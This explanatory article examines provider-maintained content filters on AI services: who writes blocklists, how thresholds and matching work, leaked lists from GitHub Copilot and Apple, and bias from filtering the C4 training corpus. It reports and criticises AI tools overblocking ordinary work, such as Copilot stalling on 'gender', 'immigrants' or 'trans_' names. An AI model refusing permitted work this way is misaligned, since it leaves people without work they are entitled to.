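# Who decides what is blocked in provider-maintained content filters

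## What a provider-maintained filter is and what its users can see

A content filter is software that checks a piece of text and either allows or blocks it. Businesses that build products on AI models use such filters on both what people type and what the model writes back, to keep out material such as insults, threats and sexual content. Many use a filter that comes with the model instead of building their own. The company selling the model continues to choose the filter's words, train its classifiers and update both. This saves the business work, but it also lets the supplier make some decisions about what language is acceptable. The people typing never deal with that supplier, and the business itself usually cannot read the supplier's word lists.

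The provider is the company that builds and maintains the filter, such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft, OpenAI or Google. The deployer is the business or developer that uses the provider's filter in its own product, such as a bank with a customer-service chatbot. The end user is the person typing to the chatbot. That person deals only with the bank and may not see the name of the company whose filter is running.

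### One message from start to finish

Suppose the bank's chatbot runs on Amazon Bedrock, the AWS service through which businesses rent AI models. Bedrock's filters are called Guardrails, and AWS explains the process in *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works*. When a customer types a question, Guardrails checks it against every filter the bank has turned on, running the checks in parallel to save time. If any filter finds something to block, Bedrock drops the request to the model and sends back a notice. Otherwise the model writes an answer, and Guardrails checks that too. If the answer fails, a notice replaces it, although the bank can choose to mask personal data and let the rest of the answer through. An answer that passes reaches the bank's application unchanged.

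The bank writes the notice that customers see when Guardrails blocks something. If the bank doesn't change the default, they see "Sorry, the model cannot answer this question", as reproduced in a tutorial on DZone, a site for software developers. That wording is a little misleading, because a word list, rather than a limit of the model, may have stopped the question. It also doesn't tell customers that a filter exists or who maintains it. Mistaken blocks cost the bank money, because AWS charges for checking a question that Guardrails blocks, and when Guardrails blocks an answer, the bank pays for the unseen answer too.

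Microsoft's Azure cloud follows the same order with different signals. According to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, a blocked prompt (the text sent to the model) produces an HTTP 400 error, the web's standard code for a faulty request. A blocked answer comes back as an ordinary response, normally with no text and with "content_filter" given as the reason for stopping. If the application streams the answer as the model writes it, the user may have read part of it before the filter cuts it off. If the filter is down or too slow, the request completes unfiltered, and a deployer can find this out only by looking for an error entry in the response data. Microsoft is also previewing two more checks for AI agents, which are models that can operate other software. One check covers the instruction an agent sends to a tool, and the other covers what the tool sends back.

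OpenAI's moderation endpoint is a free service that scores text or images against categories OpenAI defines, but leaves any blocking to the deployer. A deployer can call it separately or request scores along with a model's answer. In the second case, the model writes its answer as usual and the deployer decides, through its own code, what to show. OpenAI tells developers to treat the scores as signals for their own policy and warns that even a model's refusal can trigger a flag if it discusses the harmful subject.

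### Lists, classifiers and their errors

A blocklist is a list of words, phrases or patterns whose presence triggers a block. A managed list is a blocklist that the provider writes and updates and that the deployer can neither read nor edit. Bedrock has only one, for profanity. AWS's *Remove a specific list of words and phrases from conversations* says only that the list follows "conventional definitions of profanity" and is "continually updated". AWS doesn't specify whose conventions the list follows, which languages it covers or how often it is updated. According to AWS's *GuardrailManagedWords*, the deployer can choose whether to apply the list to questions, answers or both, and whether a match blocks the text or is only reported.

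A deployer can also keep its own blocklist alongside the managed list, typically for competitors' names or terms specific to its trade. Bedrock allows up to 10,000 items of up to three words each, and Guardrails matches them exactly. Azure also allows up to 10,000 terms per list, but each can be up to 1,000 characters long, and it accepts regular expressions, which are patterns that can match many spellings at once. A new term takes about five minutes to take effect.

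The custom list can only add blocked words. None of the settings AWS gives for the managed list exempts a single word, so a bank that disagrees with one entry can accept it, set the whole list to report matches without blocking them, or turn the list off. The last two options affect every word on the list, and the bank doesn't know how many there are.

A category filter is a trained classifier that scores text for a kind of content, such as hate or violence. Unlike a word list, it can give a high score to a sentence even if none of its words would be on a list. The filter blocks or flags text that scores above a cut-off, called the threshold.

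Suppose the bank blocks anything that scores 0.5 or more for violence. One customer asks "How do I kill a standing order?" and the classifier scores the question 0.6, so the filter blocks it. This is a false positive, because the question is harmless. Another customer writes "You had better watch your back tonight", which scores 0.4 and gets through. This is a false negative, because the filter should have blocked it. Raising the threshold to 0.7 would let the harmless question through but still miss the threat. Lowering it to 0.3 would block the threat, but also more harmless questions. No threshold gets both messages right, because the classifier scored the harmless question higher than the threat.

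A filter's mistakes can be hard for users to explain. In *False Positives in Azure OpenAI Content Filtering*, a post on Microsoft's support forum, a developer described a French instruction telling a chatbot to ask new users whether they preferred the formal or the informal "you". Azure blocked it as "Sexual (medium)". The error message gave the category and level but didn't show which words had raised the score.

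Blocklists and classifiers can also partly make up for each other's gaps. In a post on Microsoft's community site, another developer described adding a Cantonese term for wrist-cutting to a custom blocklist because the existing filter did not recognise it. Azure then blocked prompts containing the term, though its self-harm classifier still rated them "safe". However, the filter did not run on the model's output. The response cheerfully explained the term as a word for clapping, and its data included the note "The contents are not filtered".

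Providers rarely show thresholds as numbers. They use named settings instead, and the same name can mean strict on one service and lenient on another. On Amazon Bedrock, a "high" filter strength means a low threshold for blocking. In an example from AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, a filter at high strength blocks text even when the classifier has low confidence that it is violent. On Azure, "low" is the strict setting because it catches content of low severity and everything worse. Microsoft's *Configure content filters* explains this correctly, but Microsoft's overview of the same filters labels "low" the least restrictive setting and "high" the most restrictive, even though its descriptions of how the settings behave imply the reverse. A deployer who relied on those labels would make the filter stricter when trying to loosen it, or looser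 when trying to tighten it.

The levels also measure different things. On Azure, "medium" describes how severe the content is. On Google's Gemini API, which developers use to call Google's Gemini models, it describes how likely the content is to be unsafe. Google's *Safety settings* illustrates the difference with two sentences, "The robot punched me" and "The robot slashed me up." The first might get the higher probability, though many readers would find the second worse. Google's cloud platform for businesses uses both measures by default, and a high value on either can trigger a block. A company that keeps the same settings when it moves from one service to another therefore cannot expect the same texts to pass.

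### What a deployer can change

Azure's text models come with filters for hate, violence, sexual content and self-harm, all set to block at medium severity. Any customer may move these thresholds up or down. Turning a filter off, or keeping it on only to label content, requires Microsoft's approval for Azure OpenAI models, and only "managed customers" may apply. Microsoft says that "it is not possible to become a managed customer" at present, so other deployers cannot get approval, however good their reasons. For example, a law firm that handles assault cases but is not a managed customer can set the violence filter to its most lenient level but cannot turn it off. In the newer version of the control panel, deployers can override the four filters with different settings but cannot delete them. They also cannot edit the default package and have to create their own instead.

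Profanity filtering is optional for text. Deployers can add Microsoft's ready-made list, "Profanity blocklist (English)", to a text filter. Microsoft's published default settings include profanity filtering only for prompts to image generators, where the four main filters are also stricter and block content from low severity upwards.

Microsoft gives end users some of this control in Copilot Chat, its workplace assistant. If their organisation's administrator has enabled the option, users can turn off the protection against harmful content within a conversation, for example to summarise offensive material as part of their job. A developer paying for Azure's models needs Microsoft's approval to do the same, although the products differ and the risks may too.

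Google, by contrast, leaves its adjustable filters off by default for Gemini 2.5 and later models, because it considers the models' own training sufficient for most uses. Deployers can turn on these filters, which cover harassment, hate speech, sexually explicit material and dangerous content. Deployers cannot change a further layer of filtering. *Understand and configure safety settings*, Google's guide for app developers, lists child exploitation, cyberattacks and dangerous weapons as examples of what this layer covers. Google also blocks child sexual abuse material and answers that might expose sensitive personal data such as account numbers, and offers no setting for either.

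Google offers two settings that don't block content. "Off" returns no ratings, while "block none" still returns the classifier's ratings, so a deployer can decide what to block by applying its own rules to them. On the cloud platform, however, "block none" is restricted, and Google's *Safety and content filters* describes it as unavailable to some users.

Deployers choose whether to use OpenAI's endpoint. It returns a score from 0 to 1 in each of thirteen categories, and deployers can set whatever thresholds they like on the scores, but they cannot change the categories. OpenAI publishes a definition of one or two sentences for each category, and some of these definitions settle policy questions. For instance, abuse aimed at chess players counts as harassment rather than hate because chess players are not a protected group.

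OpenAI also publishes accuracy figures by category, which the AWS, Microsoft and Google guides to their filters do not include. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) reports them on a scale where 1 means the classifier ranks every harmful text above every harmless one. The model scored 0.950 for sexual content but only 0.637 for threatening harassment, so a deployer can see that the same threshold will perform very differently from one category to the next. The tests date from the model's release in September 2024, and a single figure per category cannot show whose harmless messages the classifier wrongly flags.

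### What a block reveals

A deployer that cannot read a filter can still learn something each time the filter blocks content. How much it learns depends on what the provider sends back to the deployer's software. The end user sees only what the deployer decides to pass on.

Bedrock reveals the most about its word list. AWS's *GuardrailManagedWord*, a reference page for programmers, specifies what the response contains when the managed list is triggered: the type of list (always profanity), the action taken, and a required field called "match". AWS defines this field only as "the match for the managed word", but it evidently identifies the term. AWS's *GuardrailManagedWord* page for Bedrock's separate agent interface marks the field as optional. Nobody outside AWS can read the whole list, but deployers can see individual entries when users happen to type them. Deployers can collect these matches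 without blocking anyone, because the report-only setting returns what the filter detected and lets the text through.

Azure returns less detail. In Microsoft's sample output, the profanity entry has only two yes-or-no values, whether the filter detected profanity and whether it blocked the text, and doesn't include the word itself. The sample shows a prompt that Azure allowed, so it is weak evidence about blocked prompts, but the real error message in the Cantonese developer's post also has only those two values in its profanity entry. The developer's custom list caused that block, and Azure returned the name of the list but not the term that matched. A deployer with several thousand entries in one list would have to work out which one caused the block.

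Sometimes users cannot even tell at which stage a block happened. In another post on the same community page, a developer running long research jobs on Azure said the jobs occasionally stopped with "content_filter" as the only reason given. The developer could not tell whether the question, the model's intermediate reasoning or a retrieved document had triggered the filter, and the same file and topic did not fail every time.

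When its adjustable filters block an answer, Google returns a rating for every category and marks the one responsible. In a sample from the cloud platform, a blocked answer has a probability of 0.95 and a severity of 0.43 for dangerous content, with much lower probabilities for the other categories. The deployer can see which threshold to reconsider, but not which phrase to rewrite. Google can return much less information about a blocked prompt. The cloud platform's sample for prohibited content contains that label and something like a word count, and two of the possible reasons for a rejected prompt are "unspecified" and "other".

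In a programming reference for its cloud platform, Google also lists a code for prompts blocked because of "the terms which are included from the terminology blocklist", and it gives the same reason for cutting an answer short. The platform's guide to its safety filters does not mention this list. The guide to the Gemini API has an error code named "blocklist" but does not say who writes the list or what is on it. The reference entry does not show whether Google applies such a list today, or to whom. A deployer that received the code would know that some term had caused the block but would have nowhere to look it up.

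OpenAI's moderation endpoint returns a yes-or-no flag and a score for each category. It doesn't return a matched word because it uses a classifier, not a word list. Deployers see scores for text that passes as well as for flagged text, so they can examine near misses. This makes the scores more useful for choosing a threshold than a notice that appears only after a block.

### Versions and notice of changes

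Providers change their filters over time. AWS periodically updates the models behind Guardrails and applies the updates automatically. It lists some changes by date in its *Document history for the Amazon Bedrock User Guide*, such as a November 19, 2025 upgrade of the content filters for text about computer code. AWS gives deployers some control over when they adopt new capabilities for the content filters and for topics they have banned, but not for the profanity list (*Safeguard tiers for guardrails policies*). Microsoft's setup guides name versions of the programming interface, which don't identify the version of the list or the classifier. In *Content Filter Severity Downgrade* (2026), one customer complained that Azure's ratings had shifted even though the customer's own settings had not.

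OpenAI's *Moderations* lists the company's moderation model under a dated name, beside an alternative called "latest", so a deployer can at least specify which model it wants. But OpenAI warns that it plans to keep upgrading the model behind the endpoint and that thresholds based on its scores may need adjusting. Google ties the adjustable filters on its cloud platform to the version of the Gemini model and promises not to update them after that version is released.

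In the table, "no" means that the provider's guides describe no such option.

| Filter | List readable | List editable | Match reported | Version named | Change notice given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Bedrock profanity list | No | No; on, off or report only | Yes, in a "match" field | No | Only that updates are continual |
| Azure English profanity list | No | No; on or off | No; only whether detected | No | No |
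| OpenAI moderation endpoint | No word list; categories defined | No; deployer sets thresholds | No; flags and scores | Yes, by date | General warning of upgrades |
| Google Gemini adjustable filters | No word list; categories defined | No; deployer sets thresholds | No; category and rating | Tied to the model version (cloud platform) | No updates promised for released models (cloud platform) |

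## Where the words on a blocklist come from

Providers rarely name the people who write their blocklists or publish the criteria for adding a word. AWS's reference to "conventional definitions of profanity" is typical, and customers who ask for more detail may not get it. Mark_Stanton (2024), in *Confirm list of sensitive words*, asked Microsoft which words its employee-survey product, Glint, flags in comments, because a client wanted to check that its own list of sensitive words closely matched Microsoft's. A Microsoft employee replied that the company couldn't share its list because "it's considered Microsoft intellectual property".

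Most of what outsiders know therefore comes from a few lists that became public, some against the provider's wishes. These lists may not be typical, but they give some idea of who chooses the words and what material they start from.

Some entries begin with the judgement of whoever is in charge. In March 2026, Microsoft's Copilot community server on the chat platform Discord began blocking "Microslop", a mocking nickname for the company. Windows Central, in *Microsoft accidentally kicked off a Copilot revolt by banning the word “Microslop” on Discord*, attributed the decision to Microsoft "or at least someone on the Copilot team". Users got around the block with variants, such as a zero in place of the "o", and moderators eventually closed parts of the server. According to PCWPlus' *A Streisand-effektus*, Microsoft had described the block as temporary protection against spam. By September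 users could write the word again. This chat room filter was separate from the ones Microsoft sells with its models. But Microsoft hasn't published how it approves entries on its commercial lists either, so customers can't tell whether new entries there get more thought.

Small developers have made equally personal choices. *How to Do Things with Deep Learning Code* (2023) examines the code of public apps built on GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. One list in that code had 114 profane words but left out "goddamned", an omission the study treats as a sign of how arbitrary such lists are. Another app, This Word Does Not Exist, which invents words and definitions, screened its output for hate speech with a list of 5,763,399 words and phrases. The list opens with references to killing and scalping but also has an entry about a man who wrote to Abraham Lincoln in 1861. It is too long for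 anyone to have considered each entry, so software probably collected most of them from existing text.

Words may also come from contractors, or from lawyers responding to a legal demand. The lists that have become public don't show where each entry came from, so even someone with the whole list usually has to guess.

### GitHub Copilot's 1,170 terms

GitHub Copilot is a programming assistant that reads the code a developer is writing and suggests what comes next. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, released a preview in 2021. That year Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, a computer scientist at New York University who had already studied Copilot's tendency to suggest insecure code, found that it came with a list of 1,170 blocked terms. Copilot would not respond if the developer's text contained one of these terms, and it would not show any suggestion that contained one.

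GitHub had stored the terms as hashes. A hash function turns text into a string of characters that looks random. The same text always gives the same string, but there is no simple way to turn the string back into the text. Copilot could therefore hash the words in a developer's file and compare them with its list, without GitHub shipping a readable list of slurs. Hashing does little to hide ordinary words, because anyone who has the hashes can run a whole dictionary through the same function and look for matches. Unusual phrases are harder to recover, because someone has to think to try them.

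The recovered list contained offensive terms, but NYU's *Banned* reports that it also included "Israel", "Palestine", "communist", "liberal" and "socialist". These words have routine uses in software. A programmer building a country menu for a delivery form has to include Israel, and one tabulating election results may need a column for a liberal or socialist party.

Dolan-Gavitt called the filter "really just a list of bad words" and thought some entries looked more like attempts to avoid embarrassment than to protect users. He doubted that regulation was behind the filter, though he said GitHub might have wanted to avoid being regulated. He told NYU that, apart from altruism, companies don't want to be the subject of "the next viral thread about AI gone awry". He was guessing at GitHub's motives as an outsider, since GitHub had not explained the entries.

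The guess fits the political words better than a concern about offence would. "Israel" is not an insult, but a language model asked to complete a sentence beginning with it might write one. If GitHub could not be sure what Copilot would write on a subject, blocking the subject's name was a simple way to stop it from writing about that subject. In a public answer about whether Copilot produces offensive output, GitHub said it had filters to block offensive language in prompts and to avoid suggestions "in sensitive contexts". The second purpose could cover all five political words, but GitHub did not define a sensitive context, so developers could not work out from the answer which words would trigger the filters.

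### Copilot and the word "gender"

Developers later complained that Copilot stopped helping when their code mentioned sex or gender. One reported this as a bug on GitHub's discussion forum, in *Copilot stops working on gender related subjects*, because the behaviour was "unexpected and undocumented". The developer suspected that GitHub was embarrassed by what its model might write about gender, but pointed out that switching off the suggestions made Copilot useless in most of the affected files. A second developer, who worked in the fashion industry, needed age and gender to classify customers, considered both "entirely apolitical", and blamed an American bias. Another user suggested disguising the word by putting "x_" in front of it, which might restore the suggestions but would make the code harder for colleagues to read.

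Elsewhere, developers reported the same problem with names that began with "trans_", a common abbreviation of "transaction" in code. If they were right, the filter was reacting to part of a word about payments. Some people couldn't reproduce these failures and got Copilot to sort contacts by gender, but at least one of them had used the chat version, while the complaints were about autocomplete.

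The most careful public test is in *GitHub Copilot seem hesitant?*, a blog post by a developer who uses the statistical language R. The developer made a table of five Canadian cities, with columns including population, median age and the percentage of immigrants, and set out to write one short function per column that returned its figure for a chosen city. Copilot wrote the functions for population, age and income correctly with very little prompting. For the percentage of immigrants, it stalled in the written description, the function's name and the line selecting the column, each time where the next word should have been "immigrants" or the column's name. It then handled university education without trouble but stalled in the same three places for transgender people.

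The developer considered whether Copilot had failed to make suggestions because its training data contained fewer programs that analyse immigration or gender identity. To check, the developer had added a column for the percentage of data scientists, which Canadian censuses don't cover, although they do cover immigration. Copilot completed that function easily, so unfamiliarity is a poor explanation and the words themselves are a more likely one. But this was one informal test with one table, and the developer couldn't see which part of the system had stopped the suggestions.

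These failures could have had a cause other than the 2021 list. Ryan Salva, writing as GitHub's vice-president of product, explained in *How GitHub Copilot handles data* that Copilot checks both prompts and responses for "toxic language". He gave hate speech, sexual content, violence and evidence of self-harm as examples, which are also the four categories of Azure's standard filters. A classifier that gave "transgender" a high score for hate or sexual content would stop suggestions just as a blocklist containing the word would. Salva also wrote that Copilot cuts short or discards a response that fails any of its checks. In the editor, a suggestion cut off just before the blocked word would look much like the stalls in the R test. It would also look like the model had simply stopped generating text, which may be why some developers took a while to suspect a filter.

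GitHub's current *Application card* for autocomplete suggestions says the system blocks "harmful or offensive content, or insecure code", but it doesn't mention a word list or address the "gender" complaints. Users can choose whether Copilot blocks suggestions that match publicly available code. The guide describes no such choice for offensive content, so developers who work with medical records or census data have no documented way to relax the filter.

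GitHub says only that Copilot Chat "may include" a filter. Organisations can connect Copilot Chat to another company's model and pay that company directly, but the answers still pass through GitHub's systems, which may filter them before anyone sees them. An organisation that switched models to avoid GitHub's restrictions might therefore still be subject to some of them.

GitHub's *Application card* for the chat version also warns that summaries of a developer's changes may repeat offensive terms from those changes. This is sensible, since a summary has to describe what the changes contain. The developers who complained about "gender" were asking for something similar, because the word was already in their own files.

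The same guide gives an email address for reporting offensive content that the filter has missed. Users can also rate an answer with a thumbs up or down, but they can't rate a suggestion they never see. If GitHub uses such reports to improve its filters, it will hear more about words it failed to block than about words it blocked by mistake, so its blocklist would tend to grow.

### Apple's safety files

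Apple Intelligence is the set of AI features built into Apple's phones and computers, including suggested email replies and an image generator. In July 2025, a developer using the name BlueFalconHD published readable copies of the files that restrict those features in the public repository "apple_generative_model_safety_decrypted". Unlike Copilot's filter, which was one list with one effect, Apple's files are divided by feature and language and allow for several responses to a match.

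The simplest rules reject any text that contains an exact phrase. Others remove the phrase or replace it with different words. Some rules do the same things with patterns, so that one rule can catch several forms of a word. If a model drafts the reply "Tell that idiot I'll be late," a rejection rule for "idiot" would block the whole reply. A removal rule would leave the ungrammatical "Tell that I'll be late," and a replacement rule might produce "Tell that person I'll be late." Because the replacement reads naturally, the person using the phone would have little reason to suspect that the model had written anything else.

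Some of the first readers discussed the files in *Decrypted Apple Intelligence safety filters*, a thread on the site Tildes. One found slurs and insults that the image generator would apparently refuse to illustrate, and thought Apple wanted to avoid a headline about its AI drawing them. The same reader suggested looking for slurs that Apple had left out, to see which groups it had not thought to protect.

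Another reader compared the American and Danish lists for suggested email replies. The American list blocked "black americans", "white people" and "illegal immigrant", and the Danish one blocked the same phrases in Danish. The reader had expected the Danish words for "migrant" or "gypsy", which are more relevant to prejudice in Denmark, and concluded that Apple mainly wanted to avoid bad publicity in the United States.

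The comparison is good evidence that someone translated an American list, because a Danish team starting from scratch would probably not include "black americans". It is much weaker evidence of Apple's motive. Translating a finished list is also faster and cheaper than writing a new one for every country, so a company could do it without considering the press. A missing word doesn't show that Danish users were unprotected either, since another file or a classifier might have covered it. The reader also found the repository "very difficult to understand" and was comparing lists for one feature.

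Apple (2025) reported that it also removes "profanity and unsafe material" from the text used to train its 2025 models. The published files show that Apple still considered output rules necessary. A model can learn what an insult means from text that only discusses it, and most of the phrases on the email list, such as "white people", are not profanity and would probably have stayed in the training text.

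### A photo company's list in AI training

One Tildes reader proposed copying Apple's rules into other systems to make them harder to use for racism and sexism. Developers have borrowed lists like this for years. The best-documented example began with Shutterstock, a stock photograph company, which used its "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, and Otherwise Bad Words" to keep certain words out of its search suggestions and recommendations. Shutterstock put the list on GitHub, where anyone could read it, copy it or propose additions.

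In 2019, Google researchers used the list for a very different purpose, to filter C4 (the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus), a huge collection of web pages for training language models. They discarded every page that contained any of the listed words.

Blocking a harmless word does much more damage in C4 than in Shutterstock's search box. Customers can still type a word that the search box doesn't suggest, but if a health clinic's page is left out of C4 because it names a part of the body, a model trained on C4 learns nothing from that page. A word that was reasonable to leave out of search suggestions was not necessarily a good reason to discard a page. Explanations of each entry might have helped Google decide which words to use, but the list had none.

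Dodge, Sap, Marasović and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, measured the effect by rebuilding C4 with and without the blocklist. The blocklist reduced the collection from about 395 million documents to 365 million, and from 198 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) to 156 billion. It removed about 8% of the documents but 21% of the text, so the discarded documents were on average more than three times as long as those that remained. This is to be expected when a single match is enough to remove a document, because longer documents have more chances to include a listed word.

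The losses were also uneven between groups of writers. Dodge and colleagues used software to estimate the dialect of each document and calculated how many the list had removed:

| Estimated dialect of the document | Share removed by the blocklist |
|---|---|
| African American English | 42% |
| Hispanic-aligned English | 32% |
| White-aligned English | 6.2% |
| Other English | 7.2% |

Software assigned these labels from patterns of vocabulary, and the researchers did not know who wrote each page. Such software can mislabel individual documents, but the gap between 42% and 6.2% is too wide for a few wrong labels to explain.

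Dodge and colleagues also found that documents naming a sexual orientation, such as "gay", "lesbian" or "bisexual", were more likely to be removed than those naming a race or ethnicity. Many of the removed pages were pornographic, but not all. The researchers read 50 removed documents that mentioned "lesbian" and 50 that mentioned "gay", and judged 22% and 36% of them, respectively, to be neither offensive nor sexual. They then sorted a sample of 100,000 removed documents into 50 groups by vocabulary. Only 16 of the groups, containing 31% of the documents, were mainly sexual. Others dealt with medicine, science, law or politics.

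*Mitigating harm in language models with conditional-likelihood filtration* (2021) collects examples of commonly blocked words from the One Billion Word Benchmark, a standard set of sentences for testing language models. The example for "gays" is a question about whether gay and lesbian people lack political power, and the one for "terrorist" is a report that a man once called a woman a terrorist. But the example for "raped" expresses a wish that people facing trial be raped, and the one for "sodomy" is an attack on gay people. A filter that removes every sentence with a listed word would discard the news reports along with the abuse.

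A developer can reduce the damage without changing the words on the list. For IBM's Granite models, which write computer code, *Granite Code Models* (2024) describes a dictionary of hateful, abusive and profane keywords that IBM made itself. IBM counted how often the keywords appeared in each file of training code, including in the programmers' comments, and removed only the files that went over a limit. It set the limit after studying how the counts were distributed and reading some of the files. With this kind of rule, a long and useful program need not be removed because of one angry comment. The paper doesn't include the keywords or the limit, so outsiders can assess the method but not the choice of words.

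### Keyword lists under Chinese rules

Google could have ignored or edited Shutterstock's list. A company offering a chatbot to the public in China has less freedom, because the authorities expect it to keep a list covering the kinds of content they specify. The main text is *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, issued in February 2024. Companies follow it when they prepare the security assessment that regulators expect before a public launch. A national standard on the same subject, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect in November 2025.

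The 2024 text calls for a library of at least 10,000 keywords, which the company must keep up to date. The library has to cover 17 kinds of risk. Eight fall under violations of "core socialist values", a heading that includes terrorism, pornography, undermining state power, harming the country's image and promoting separatism. Each of these needs at least 200 keywords. The other nine concern discrimination, for instance by ethnicity, religion or sex, and need at least 100 each. These minimums add up to 2,500 keywords, so the company decides how to divide the remaining 7,500 among the risks.

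Even under these rules, employees choose most of the words. The state sets the subjects the words must cover, and a company that leaves out a political subject risks failing its assessment. An employee who is unsure about a term has good reason to add it, because the rules set a minimum size for the library but no maximum.

The text contains one check on excessive blocking. Companies must also keep at least 500 test questions that their model should answer, on subjects including China's political system, history and culture as well as gender, age, occupation and health, and the model may refuse no more than 5% of them. This doesn't protect criticism of the government, since the company writes the questions and can keep them bland. But it gives the company a reason to find out whether a keyword such as "gender" is blocking ordinary requests. GitHub's guides to Copilot set no comparable limit.

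The Chinese text also gives reasons for blocking that an outsider can read and dispute, even though the companies' keywords remain secret. Copilot's list became public without any reasons for its words. "Communist" might have been there because someone at GitHub considered it an insult, because Copilot had written something ugly after it in testing, or because GitHub had copied it from an older list. A developer who wanted the word removed would need a different argument in each case. If it was blocked as an insult, American politics had also limited what Copilot could suggest to a programmer in Nepal or Portugal, where parties with "Communist" in their names run in ordinary elections.

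## How a list matches text, and why innocent words are blocked

Predicting what a blocklist will block requires knowing both the words on it and how the software compares them with a message. A filter blocks "class" if it looks for "ass" anywhere in the text, but not if it looks for "ass" only as a separate word. AWS describes Bedrock's word filters as "exact match" but doesn't specify whether a capital letter or a plural ending prevents a match.

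### From message to match

The software usually starts by normalising the text, or converting it to a standard form. It might change capitals to lowercase and remove accents, so that a single entry covers several ways of writing a word. Normalising can also create matches that weren't in the original text. If the software deletes spaces, "as suspected" becomes "assuspected", which contains "ass". If it removes accents from Spanish, "año" (year) becomes "ano" (anus).

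The software may then split the text into words. In English it can mostly split at spaces, but someone still has to decide how to treat hyphens, apostrophes and underscores. This may explain the developers' reports that Copilot stalled on names beginning with "trans_". If the software treats the underscore as a gap, it splits "trans_total" into "trans" and "total", whereas treating it as a letter leaves one unfamiliar word. Chinese has no spaces between words, so software has to estimate where each one ends.

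Finally, the software compares the result with the list. Substring matching finds the banned letters anywhere, including inside longer words. Whole-word matching requires a complete word to match an entry exactly. Phrase matching finds several words in a fixed order. Pattern matching uses regular expressions, like those Azure accepts in custom lists.

The table shows how all four methods treat harmless sentences. The substring and whole-word methods look for "ass", the phrase method looks for "you ass", and the pattern method looks for "ass" or "asses" as a separate word.

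| Harmless sentence | Substring | Whole word | Phrase | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The class starts at nine. | Blocked | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Can you assess my claim? | Blocked | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Wild asses live in the desert. | Blocked | Passes | Passes | Blocked |
| An ass is smaller than a horse. | Blocked | Blocked | Passes | Blocked |
| My manager wrote "you ass" in an email. | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |

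The phrase method makes the fewest mistakes here, but it would miss "what an ass", which the other three would catch. Only substring matching would catch "dumbass". People can get past any of these methods by deliberately misspelling a word, and each new rule against misspellings gives the filter another way to match an innocent word.

### Banned letters inside another word

Programmers call the substring error the Scunthorpe problem, after an English town whose second to fifth letters spell an obscene word. In April 1996, the local newspaper reported that a resident, Doug Blackie, had tried to register with the internet provider AOL, and that its software had rejected his details. According to RISKS Digest (1996), an online forum about computer failures, Blackie discussed the problem with AOL's staff and found that he could register if he gave his town as "Sconthorpe".

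An AOL spokeswoman told the newspaper, "We have renamed the town in order not to cause offense", and added that technicians were working to remove the block. *What Made Scunthorpe Famous* (Smith, 2016) recounts the exchange and several later cases. Readers of RISKS Digest (1996) pointed out that the new spelling contained the same obscenity in French. One added that the "am" in "America" means the same thing in Turkish, so AOL might have to rename itself too. They were joking, but a company with customers in many countries does have to decide which languages' obscenities to block.

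In 2004, Google's SafeSearch, an optional filter for search results, hid the website of the Sussex Archaeological Society because "Sussex" contains "sex". Matt Cutts, a Google engineer, defended the filter by saying its users were "mostly OK with us being on the conservative side". That may be true of people who turned the filter on themselves, but Blackie hadn't chosen AOL's filter, and a bank's customers don't choose the one on its chatbot.

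Surnames cause the same trouble. Also in 2004, Microsoft's email service Hotmail rejected a Scottish man, Craig Cockburn, who pronounces his name "Coburn". German is prone to the error because it joins words, often with an "s" between them. For example, "Staatsexamen" (state examination) contains "sex".

The name Scunthorpe was still causing problems twenty years after AOL's poor fix. In April 2016, Facebook let a band post about its show in the town but wouldn't let it pay to promote the post. In October 2026, the games publisher Chaosium said it was renaming a god from H. P. Lovecraft's horror stories, largely because automatic filters detected a racial slur in the name. Chaosium didn't control the filters, so it changed the spelling, as Blackie had thirty years earlier.

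### Words with two meanings

Whole-word matching would have let Scunthorpe through, but it doesn't help when the banned word also has an innocent meaning. AOL had this problem a few months before Blackie's complaint. In late 1995 it banned the word "breast", then backed down after several days of online protests by breast cancer patients, according to *AOL Censors Gay Video Titles, Finds "Buns" Acceptable but "Studs" Too Sleazy* (1995), an item in an American Civil Liberties Union bulletin.

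AOL met the patients' demand quickly because it ran both the service and the list. If "breast" were on Bedrock's managed list, patients using a clinic's chatbot would complain to the clinic, which couldn't remove the word.

Specialists run into this error often, because ordinary terms in their work can be slang elsewhere. In 2020, the platform hosting an online palaeontology conference blocked the word "bone". Filters also catch names. In 2008, OneNewsNow, a news site run by a conservative Christian group, used software that changed "gay" to "homosexual". Smith recounts that it also changed the surname of the sprinter Tyson Gay in a story about him. Blocking a full name doesn't solve the problem, because people share names. The Independent's *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things* describes how ChatGPT abruptly ended chats in late 2024 when it tried to write "David Mayer". OpenAI fixed that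 name without explaining the cause to the newspaper, but several other names still produced an error.

The chatbot of the British bank Virgin Money made a similar mistake in January 2025. David Birch, a financial technology commentator, asked it whether he could merge two of his Virgin Money ISAs, which are tax-free savings accounts. The chatbot replied, "Please don't use words like that", and threatened to end the conversation. Hogg (2025), in *Virgin Money chatbot tells off customer who typed word ‘virgin’*, reports that the bank apologised, removed the chatbot and confirmed that Birch could merge the accounts.

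The obvious explanation is that "virgin" was on a blocklist and nobody had made an exception for the bank's own name. The bank said there was "more at work than just single word exception", but didn't say what, and added that the chatbot was an older one. A person familiar with the matter told Hogg that it used basic language processing, and the bank's newer assistant, Redi, handled the same request normally. So the case is weak evidence about current AI models, but it shows how badly a general-purpose list can suit a particular business. A provider could reasonably put "virgin" on a list of sexual terms for thousands of customers, but at Virgin Money the word would appear in some of the most routine questions.

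### Words quoted or discussed

The manager's email in the table shows another kind of error. The word "ass" has its usual insulting meaning there, but the person typing is reporting the insult, not making it. Philosophers distinguish between using a word and mentioning it. "Bananas have a peel" uses the word "bananas", while "'Bananas' has seven letters" mentions it.

A filter that ignores the difference between using a phrase and mentioning it can silence people who object to abuse. Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, studied pairs of texts in which one person makes a hateful or false claim and another disputes it. One reply traces "the charge that Jews are born greedy" to medieval stereotypes. On average, the two texts in a pair shared a run of between three and four words. A blocklist containing the shared phrase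 would block both texts.

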